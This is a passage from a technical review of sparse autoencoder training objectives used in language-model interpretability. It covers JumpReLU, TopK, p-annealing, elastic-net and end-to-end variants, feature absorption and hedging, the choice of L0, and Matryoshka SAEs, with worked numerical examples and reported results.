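‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The SAEs in Gemma Scope are of this type. On any single input, a small change in θ almost never switches the latent on or off, so the exact slope is zero. But the average over many inputs does change smoothly. Raising θ a little switches the latent off on all the inputs whose pre-activation was just above it, and the number of such inputs depends on how densely the pre-activations lie near θ. Training estimates this density from the inputs that fall within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold:

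slope of L0 with respect to θ ≈ −1/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

slope of f with respect to θ ≈ −θ/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

Such substitutes are called straight-through estimators. If the window has width ε = 0.1 and contains 2% of inputs, the average slope of L0 is −0.2, so raising θ by 0.01 should lower L0 by about 0.002. For a latent orthogonal to all others, switching off an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λ. The threshold therefore settles where θ² = λ, as it would under an exact L0 penalty.

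### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adapted it in 2024 from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoders. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and trains on the reconstruction error alone:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The loss in a TopK autoencoder doesn't push the kept activations towards zero, so it doesn't systematically shrink them. The researcher also sets the L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. However, as Makhzani and Frey had found, latents that are never selected stay dead. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

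TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, whether it is simple or complicated. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda in 2024, instead keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B inputs. For example, with k = 1 and two inputs that have orthogonal directions at strengths (3, 2, 1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), TopK keeps the 3 and the 0.5, for a total squared error of 5.05, while BatchTopK keeps the 3 and the 2, for an error of 1.30. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection so that the code for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

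Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, states that JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK give significantly better reconstruction at a given sparsity. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, however, L1 SAEs were more repeatable across random seeds than TopK SAEs.

### Changing the shape of the penalty

The p-annealing method keeps the ordinary ReLU encoder and gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to L0. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, penalise

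λ (f₁^p + f₂^p + … + f_M^p)

One alternative to the L1 penalty sums f^p over the latents, where f is a latent's activation. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 the sum approaches the number of active latents. Training holds p at 1 for the first part and then lowers it linearly to 0.2. The slope of each term is p·f^(p−1), which at p = 0.2 is about 1.26 for an activation of 0.1 but only 0.08 for an activation of 3. The L1 slope is 1 for both. The modified penalty therefore still pushes weak activations to zero but shrinks strong ones much less than L1 does.

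Starting directly at a low p worked worse in their early experiments, because such a penalty is strongly non-convex, which made training more likely to get stuck in a local optimum. Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty, so after each change they multiply λ by the old sum divided by the new one, both computed on recent batches, to keep the overall penalty about the same.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on small language models trained on the move lists of chess and Othello games. In board games, researchers can list many features a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each feature, they found the latent that best detects it and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The coverage is the average of these scores.

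SAEs with p-annealing had better reconstruction than SAEs with a constant L1 penalty, and higher coverage of the researchers' own list of features. Their coverage was about the same as that of Gated SAEs, which recovered more of the chess model's loss in some comparisons but took more computation to train. The best coverage of piece positions by any SAE was 0.48 on chess and 0.52 on Othello, whereas linear probes trained for each property reached 0.98 and 0.99. The experiments did not include a natural language model or systematic human ratings.

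### How much the activation function matters

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each fix the function that turns pre-activations into activations. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, make it trainable:

f = C_out · max(0, P(z/C_in) / Q(z/C_in))

All latents share the same polynomials P and Q, which have degrees 9 and 8 respectively. Q is constructed to be at least 1, which prevents division by zero. The polynomials' 18 trainable coefficients and the scales C_in and C_out add 20 parameters in total.

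A Rational SAE starts from an SAE that someone has already trained:

1. Copy the encoder and decoder.
2. Set the coefficients so that the new function imitates the old one. This is exact for ReLU and approximate for JumpReLU and TopK.
3. Train everything on about 20 million tokens, with a penalty that holds the L0 at its original value.

Since the function can represent ReLU exactly, the best Rational SAE cannot be worse than the best ReLU SAE on the training objective. How much better it is depends on the data. The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 100, for three SAEs of width 4,096 on Pythia-160M. As a control, Yin and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning with the activation function fixed.

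| Original SAE | L0 | Error before | After, function fixed | After, function trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

In the first column of errors, the ReLU SAE has about twice the error of the other two older types, JumpReLU and TopK. Its lower L0 explains part of this difference, but Yin and colleagues also found a gap between ReLU and TopK at matched L0 values of about 40 and 80. The Rational SAE closed about 80% of that gap. JumpReLU and TopK have nearly equal errors, but JumpReLU raises the language model's loss slightly less, by 0.116 compared with 0.125 for TopK.

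Training the activation function helps the ReLU SAE a lot and the others only a little. Starting from ReLU, the function develops a smooth version of the jump at zero that JumpReLU has by design, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting a known fault of L1-trained ReLU SAEs.

The largest gains were also on very dense SAEs. The error fell by 75% on a ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M with an L0 of 501, and by 69% on one for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 1,272. It fell by only 3% on a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small with an L0 of 51, although the damage to the language model's loss fell by 29%. The error fell by between 0.9% and 13.3% on the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in the main comparison.

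These gains are in reconstruction. The only test of the latents' quality was a probe that classified labelled concepts using the whole dictionary. Its accuracy was 93.71% for the Rational SAE and 93.69% for the original ReLU SAE. Such a probe can do well even if no single latent matches a concept, so this result is weak evidence about interpretability.

### Feature starvation and the adaptive elastic net

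Another group of proposals draws on later work on the lasso. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) attribute dead latents to unstable codes and call the problem "feature starvation". When decoder directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can move the best L1 code from one latent to another. They argue that a one-layer encoder cannot learn such a code, so some latents stop firing.

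Their loss combines two ideas from regression:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_M f_M) + λ₂‖f‖²

The weights w_i come from the adaptive lasso, which reduces shrinkage by penalising a coefficient less if a first estimate of it is large. The squared term comes from the elastic net, which makes the solution stable when predictors are correlated. Suppose two latents have the same direction and their activations must add up to 3. The L1 penalty is 3 for every split, so the solution is arbitrary. The sum of squares is 9 for (3, 0), 5 for (2, 1) and 4.5 for (1.5, 1.5), so the equal split minimises the squared term. This solution is stable, but it uses two latents when one would be enough. In the language-model experiments λ₂ is only 0.0001, so the squared term should matter mainly for directions that are almost identical.

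An SAE trains on a stream of data, so there is no first estimate to set the weights. Chaudhry and colleagues use a running average h_i of each latent's activation over all inputs:

w_i = √(h_ref / h_i), limited to between 0.01 and 10

where h_ref is the average of h_i over the most active 5% of latents. A latent whose average is a hundredth of h_ref gets ten times the normal penalty, and one whose average is four times h_ref gets half. The weights start at 1 and move to these values after a warm-up period.

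The analogy with regression is imperfect because a regression coefficient is a single number, while a latent's activation varies between inputs and its average depends on how often it fires. A latent for a rare feature has a low average even if it activates strongly whenever the feature is present, so it receives a heavy penalty and should shrink more. Shrinkage did not disappear in the published results. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 128, the new method scored 0.876 on a shrinkage measure where higher is better, compared with 0.954 for TopK.

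The main comparison with TopK gives the share of dead latents and the variance explained:

| Language model | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
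| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The adaptive elastic net had fewer dead latents than TopK in every row but the first, but it explained less variance in every row. The loss of fit is severe at an L0 of about 32 on Llama. The adaptive elastic net beat TopK on both measures only on synthetic data with strongly correlated directions, where 41% of its latents were dead, compared with 98% for TopK, and it explained 0.507 of the variance, compared with 0.470.

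The TopK SAEs were also trained without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents. Omitting it makes sense for isolating the effect of the penalty, but the table therefore overstates the elastic net's practical advantage.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that using more of the dictionary matters because rare features may otherwise have no latent. This is plausible, but they did not measure interpretability, and a latent can fire without representing anything. Their measures of redundancy are also hard to interpret. TopK on Llama learned at least two nearly identical directions at every L0, which is clearly wasteful. But they treat a higher 90th-percentile similarity between directions as better on Pythia and worse on Llama. Their method does better by both standards, so this measure is little evidence for it.

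### Adding a penalty to TopK

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) finds that adding a suitable sparsity penalty can still help a TopK SAE, even though TopK was meant to make such penalties unnecessary. A latent in such an SAE can respond moderately to many inputs without making the top k for any of them, and nothing in the loss discourages this. The paper tests two penalties on the activations before the top-k selection, each added separately to the usual loss.

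The off-support L1 penalty is the sum of the activations outside the top k. It pushes these activations towards zero without directly shrinking the top k. The L1/L2 penalty is the sum of all the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is √n for n equal activations, so its square is a kind of effective number of active latents. For activations of 3, 1 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.38 and the effective number is 1.9. Shrinking every activation by the same factor does not reduce the ratio.

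Both penalties skip latents that are not in the top k for any input in the current batch. These latents get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so the penalty would only push them further towards zero. In one setting with the off-support penalty, removing this exception raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of three vision models, using two image datasets and k = 32, 64 and 128. Their main measure of interpretability, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. They also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. The table shows ImageNet results at k = 32, with plain TopK before each arrow and the off-support penalty after it.

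| Vision model | Variance explained | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 → 0.774 | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.220 → 0.278 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.285 → 0.310 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.776 → 0.780 | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.244 → 0.384 |

The off-support penalty raised mean monosemanticity in all 18 settings with almost no change in reconstruction quality. The L1/L2 penalty usually raised it by less, and twice lowered it very slightly, but it made the SAE less dependent on the k used in training. When the user kept fewer latents than in training, error rose less with the L1/L2 penalty than with plain TopK. An ordinary L1 penalty on all activations, including the selected ones, damaged reconstruction much more and gave a lower peak in monosemanticity.

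This is some of the better evidence that an objective can improve interpretability without improving fit. However, the researchers chose each λ to maximise monosemanticity on validation data, and they computed that score with the same vision model whose outputs the SAE was decomposing. Class purity is a more independent check, but it favours narrow latents. For example, a latent that responded perfectly to stripes would still have low purity. The study also included no language model or blinded human ratings.

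### Matching the language model's output

All the objectives so far leave the fit term alone, so training takes no account of how sensitive the language model is to each error. End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced for SAEs in 2024, adds a term for this. It runs the model with the reconstruction in place, as researchers do to measure delta LM loss, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The new fit term is

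‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL

The squared error stays in the loss because many different activations can lead to similar outputs. With KL divergence alone, an SAE could learn reconstructions that produce the right predictions but are far from the original activations.

End-to-end training takes a lot of computation. For ordinary SAEs, the language model runs only once, up to the chosen layer, and several SAEs can share the resulting activations. With a KL term, every training step uses the whole model and requires two forward passes and a backward pass. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, running the language model can take up to 48 times as much computation. Researchers also cannot shuffle activations from different texts, which normally improves training.

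Karvonen found that most of this extra computation is unnecessary. He trained SAEs on squared error alone and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. For each batch, the KL divergence is multiplied by α, the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, so that both terms have the same size. The combined fit term is half their sum, which equals the squared error. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, for example, α is 500 and the combined term is still 200. A sparsity coefficient chosen for the first phase therefore remains roughly suitable in the second.

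The short fine-tune reduced the rise in the language model's loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with an autoencoder width of about 65,000 and 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. It did worse at k = 20, where it had not fully converged.

Small adjustments to the language model's weights or a simple layer after the SAE achieved similar gains, but combining them with the fine-tune added almost nothing. Even a rank-2 update to the SAE's own weights captured more than half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct.

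Fine-tuning had mixed effects on interpretability, as measured by SAEBench. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which checks whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a subject and leave related facts intact. They did worse on a test of removing a spurious cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, with gains on the spurious-cue test and losses on RAVEL. ReLU SAEs may have changed more because L1 training had left them with shrinkage and a higher error, so fine-tuning had more to correct.

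SAEs trained end to end from the start did clearly worse on several tests, including RAVEL and the spurious-cue test, even though the language model's loss was about the same as with the fine-tuned SAEs. They appear to have learned different latents that serve the model's predictions equally well. Karvonen suggests that the worse results may come from not shuffling the data, because neighbouring tokens in a batch are correlated. But the SAEs trained on squared error in this comparison used the same unshuffled order, so the lack of shuffling cannot fully explain the difference unless it does more harm in combination with the KL term.

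He also raises the possibility that end-to-end SAEs are more faithful to what the language model computes, and that they score lower on the tests because that computation is less tidy than the concepts being tested. If so, a lower score would not always mean a worse dictionary. For tracing how a model produces a particular output, the smaller error may be more useful than a higher score, since whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation.

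## How too much or too little sparsity distorts the learned features

An SAE's L0 affects what its latents represent, whichever objective enforces it. When the L0 or the width doesn't suit the data, latents can split features, absorb them or mix them. These problems can look alike in a list of latents, but they have different causes, and a change that reduces one may worsen another.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

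Extra width causes feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace a narrow SAE's single latent for a general feature. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens starting with capital L and lowercase l in a Gemma Scope SAE, and noted that the pair may be more or less useful than a single latent, depending on the purpose.

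Feature absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is its child. An SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and switching off the "starts with S" latent on that word. The general latent then has an exception that nobody would guess from the examples on which it fires.

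Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for correlated features. A feature without its own latent leaves a reconstruction error, which the SAE can reduce by adding some of that feature's direction to the latents of features that tend to occur with it. *Feature Hedging* (2025), by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, describes this in SAEs that are too narrow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing they found at low L0 as a version of the same problem, because an SAE with enough latents can still be unable to activate all the ones it needs for a single input.

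An L1 penalty encourages absorption but can prevent hedging. In one toy model in *Feature Hedging*, a second feature is present in 20% of the inputs that contain the first and in 10% of the others. An SAE with too few latents to represent the features separately mixed them at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A mixed latent also fires when only the second feature is present, and at the higher coefficient the added L1 penalty outweighed the reduction in reconstruction error. An SAE with enough latents learned both features correctly.

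### Absorption in numbers

In a simple example, a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂ are orthogonal, have length 1, and each have strength 1 when present. Every input is either f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂. The table compares a dictionary that keeps the two features separate with one in which the child's latent has absorbed the parent.

| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
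| Activations when f₁ is alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations when both are present | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| L1 when both are present | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| L0 when both are present | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so any L1 or L0 penalty, however small, favours the absorbed one. An ordinary encoder can also compute the absorbed code. If the first latent's encoder direction is f₁ − f₂, its activation is 1 on f₁ and 0 on f₁ + f₂.

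Gradient descent can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the second decoder direction is proportional to f₂ + δf₁, with δ between 0 and 1, and the activations adjust to keep the reconstruction perfect. The L1 when both features are present is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The L1 decreases over the whole range, so the correct dictionary, at δ = 0, is not a local minimum. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the decoder directions may grow longer, so the L1 falls from 2 to 1.

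They also trained SAEs with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE absorbed the parent (feature 0), as in the table, but still learned the other two features correctly. The SAE had as many latents as features, so a lack of width cannot explain the absorption.

Absorption is often partial in less tidy data. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent activated at 1.00 on the parent alone and at 0.22 when the parent and child both had strength 1. If the parent's strength fell to 0.75 while the child was present, the latent switched off. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was weaker, and the parent's latent activated at 0.67 when both were present.

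### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a concept with known answers, the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples and then asked for the first letter of a new token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that token and found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

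None of the Gemma Scope SAEs performed as well as the probes. At low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens, while at high L0 they caught more tokens but also fired on more of the wrong ones. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 also varied by letter.

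The main case study is an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59. One of its latents appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. This second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the first latent's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

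Chanin and colleagues then set the "short" latent to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the answer S fell. It fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the absorbed component.

To measure absorption on a larger scale, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, but they found absorption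 in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. The measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together, so the true rates are probably higher.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to cover both cases and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Absorption again fell as L0 rose, and it increased with width for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most absorption. Gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption, so a better fit did not guarantee less absorption.

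### Mixing below the true L0

A higher L0 reduces absorption and also prevents a kind of mixing that doesn't require a hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this mixing in synthetic data, where the true L0, the average number of features present per input, is known. Their smallest model has five features, each present in 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature is correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. When the SAE's L0 was 1.8, its latents drifted away from the correct solution.

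A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each contained some of the first feature. This amount was negative when the correlations were negative, and no mixing occurred when the features were uncorrelated. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative mixing could be especially confusing in a language model, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Steering the model towards French poetry with this latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, and the negative of a feature direction may have no meaning in the model.

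The larger model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. In this model, an SAE that started too sparse failed to recover, while one trained at an L0 of 11 throughout learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for common features were the worst.

### Why the correct dictionary is not a local minimum

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary. Their theorem covers orthogonal features and a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, no biases, and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Starting from the correct dictionary, tilt the latent for feature i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction is proportional to fᵢ + εfⱼ. What matters is the inputs that contain both features, at strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but on which latent j just misses the top k. The error in these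 two directions is

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

On inputs of the first kind, the slope of the error at ε = 0 is −2mᵢmⱼ, so a small tilt reduces the error in proportion to ε. On all other inputs, the tilt changes nothing or adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. For example, with mᵢ = 2, mⱼ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error on an input of the first kind falls from 1 to 0.63, while the error on an input that contains only feature i rises from 0 to 0.04.

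The theorem applies whenever some inputs have more than k features. If the number of features varies between inputs, this includes a TopK SAE with k equal to the true L0, because L0 is an average and some inputs exceed it. So the correct dictionary is almost never an exact minimum of the TopK loss. The proof doesn't show how far training moves the dictionary from the correct one, and the damage could be small if few inputs have more than k features. BatchTopK avoids much of the problem by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs, which is probably why it could learn the correct features at the true L0.

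The proof also doesn't explain the negative mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the same argument covers it, but strengths are always positive, so the derived slope favours only positive mixing, even between unrelated features. Biases may explain the difference, since the trained SAEs had them and the theorem excludes them. A decoder bias can add the average amount of whatever the SAE leaves out. Mixing then helps only if the missing amount of feature j tends to be above average when latent i is active, which favours positive mixing, or below average, which favours negative mixing.

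### Why a trade-off plot rejects the correct SAE

The usual way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve, can mislead, as the earlier example shows. In it, two orthogonal features of strength 1 occur together in half the inputs and alone in a quarter each, so the true L0 is 1.5. One dictionary contains the two features, and the other has its first direction tilted 38° towards the second feature. The table gives the average squared error with the best codes, ignoring biases.

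| Average L0 | Correct dictionary | Tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.09 |

When only one latent can be active per input, a dictionary with a correct latent for each of two features cannot reconstruct one of them whenever both are present. A latent tilted from the first feature towards the second reconstructs most of both, but it produces a moderate error when the first appears alone. At the true L0, the correct dictionary is better because it can activate both latents together.

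Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same reversal in the 50-feature model. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the SAE built from the true features. Trained SAEs also had lower errors at the other L0 values below 11. A new training method that returned exactly the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods in the usual plot.

Comparing training objectives by their error at a fixed L0 is therefore less reliable, but it can still be useful. Above the true L0, mixing features no longer lowers the error. Two methods may also both be so far from the correct dictionary that the one with the lower error has learned the better dictionary. Nobody knows which of these situations applies in a language model.

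### Above the true L0

Too high an L0 also produces wrong latents, but does less damage. At an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature model, many latents were still correct, while others mixed features. This is likely because a BatchTopK SAE with more active latents than it needs can build one feature out of several directions without penalty.

JumpReLU SAEs may partly avoid the problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the same data with many values of λ, the L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range instead of falling steadily as λ rose. They credit a training method from Anthropic in which gradients through the threshold also reach the other weights.

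Clean data could also produce such a plateau. If every feature has a strength of at least 0.8 when present, and interference from other features never exceeds 0.2, any threshold between these values gives the same active latents. The threshold settles at the square root of λ, so any λ between 0.04 and 0.64 would give this result. In a language model, weak features and interference may overlap in size, so the plateau could be narrow or absent. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU SAEs did hold up better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 in tests of how well a few latents could classify labelled concepts. This is consistent with better thresholds, but it doesn't show that the L0 settled at a true value.

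### Whether real activations have a true L0

The argument so far assumes that each feature is a single direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied only features of this kind. Researchers have found other kinds. In GPT-2, for example, a group of latents represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Describing a position on a circle takes two numbers, so the day could count as one feature or two, and the true L0 depends on which count is used.

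Hierarchies also make the number of features uncertain. A picture of a golden retriever might contain one feature or three (animal, dog and breed). In synthetic data, the person who writes the generator decides this. For a language model, the answer would have to depend on how the network uses the information, and no one has a general way to determine that.

Different latents may also need different amounts of sparsity, in which case the best L0 for a whole SAE is a compromise between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined how strongly inputs project onto each latent's decoder direction in BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some latents seemed to mix features less at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them.

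The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the SAEs' latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present per input. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own. A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so this mixing, called hedging, may remain at every L0.

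A very low L0 is still risky, even though there may be no single correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate, partly from the similarity between decoder directions, that the L0 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B should be around 200–250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Calling some latents wrong assumes that a correct set exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs converge on a single, complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Their main experiments used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

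To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent's decoder direction had no close match in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7), adding it tended to reduce the error, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information. The 1,536-latent SAE had 657 of these novel latents compared with the 768-latent one, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents with a close match tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice, so the researchers used them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead.

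Adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest in groups turned one SAE into the next larger one, and the error fell on average at both stages. The error of the trained SAEs also kept falling with width, from 2.72 at the smallest to 1.14 at the largest, although the L0 stayed between 35 and 44. No width appeared to give a complete list of features.

To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in the same 768-dimensional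 space. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Wide SAEs therefore contain latents that combine latents from narrower SAEs. But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein.

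Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each object. A wider SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. It reconstructs equally well at half the L0, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

Someone who believes in true features would say that the six latents are correct and the nine are an artefact of the penalty. On that view, the experiments show that SAEs fail to find the right decomposition, not that none exists. The results fit this reading well, because one would expect hedging and missing features in narrow SAEs and merged features in wide ones. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

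Someone who doubts that true features exist could reply that both descriptions of the shapes are accurate, and that the choice depends on what one wants to explain. In this example, one could in principle decide by examining the later layers of the network. If they respond to colour and shape separately, the six latents describe the computation better, and if they respond only to particular combinations, the nine do. A network could do both in different places, and then neither list would be right throughout. The synthetic experiments cannot settle the question, because their data are generated from a fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

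### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in December 2024, try to learn general and specific latents in the same dictionary. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first m₁ of them to reconstruct the input alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the error and any sparsity penalty for each of these groups:

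Σ (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λS_m), summed over m = m₁, m₂, …, M

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and S_m is their sparsity penalty. The smallest group can afford only common, general features. This differs from HierarchicalTopK, which takes the largest activations on each input, whatever their position in the dictionary.

In the example of a parent f₁ and a child f₂, suppose the parent's latent forms the first group and both latents form the second. With separate features and an L1 penalty, the input f₁ + f₂ leaves an error of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, for a total loss of 1 + 3λ. With absorption, the parent's latent is off, so the first group reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2, for a total loss of 2 + 1.41λ. Absorption therefore gives the lower loss only if λ is above about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any λ above zero.

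In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200, including absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without affecting related ones. They were 30–40% ahead of other types on absorption and on removing a spurious cue from a classifier. However, they recovered less of the language model's loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and their advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. They also had no advantage in removing spurious cues on the smaller model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned the tested concepts less well.

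One objection to Matryoshka training is that it should cause hedging, because each early group is itself a narrow SAE. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with its child in 5%, and ignore biases and the sparsity penalty. An ordinary SAE with two latents can learn the parent's direction exactly. With two Matryoshka groups, the loss is lowest when the parent's latent tilts about 7° towards the child, because the first group has no other way to represent the child. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but causes some mixing, which should be worse for features that occur together more often.

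On synthetic data, the benefit seems to outweigh this cost. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs were the best at matching the directions of the true features and at detecting when those features were active, although they explained relatively little variance. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents were dead. All the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so the other types had to hedge too. But Matryoshka training is designed for hierarchical features, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark's features, so its advantage could be smaller on data with less hierarchy.

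## Criteria for choosing one autoencoder from a sweep

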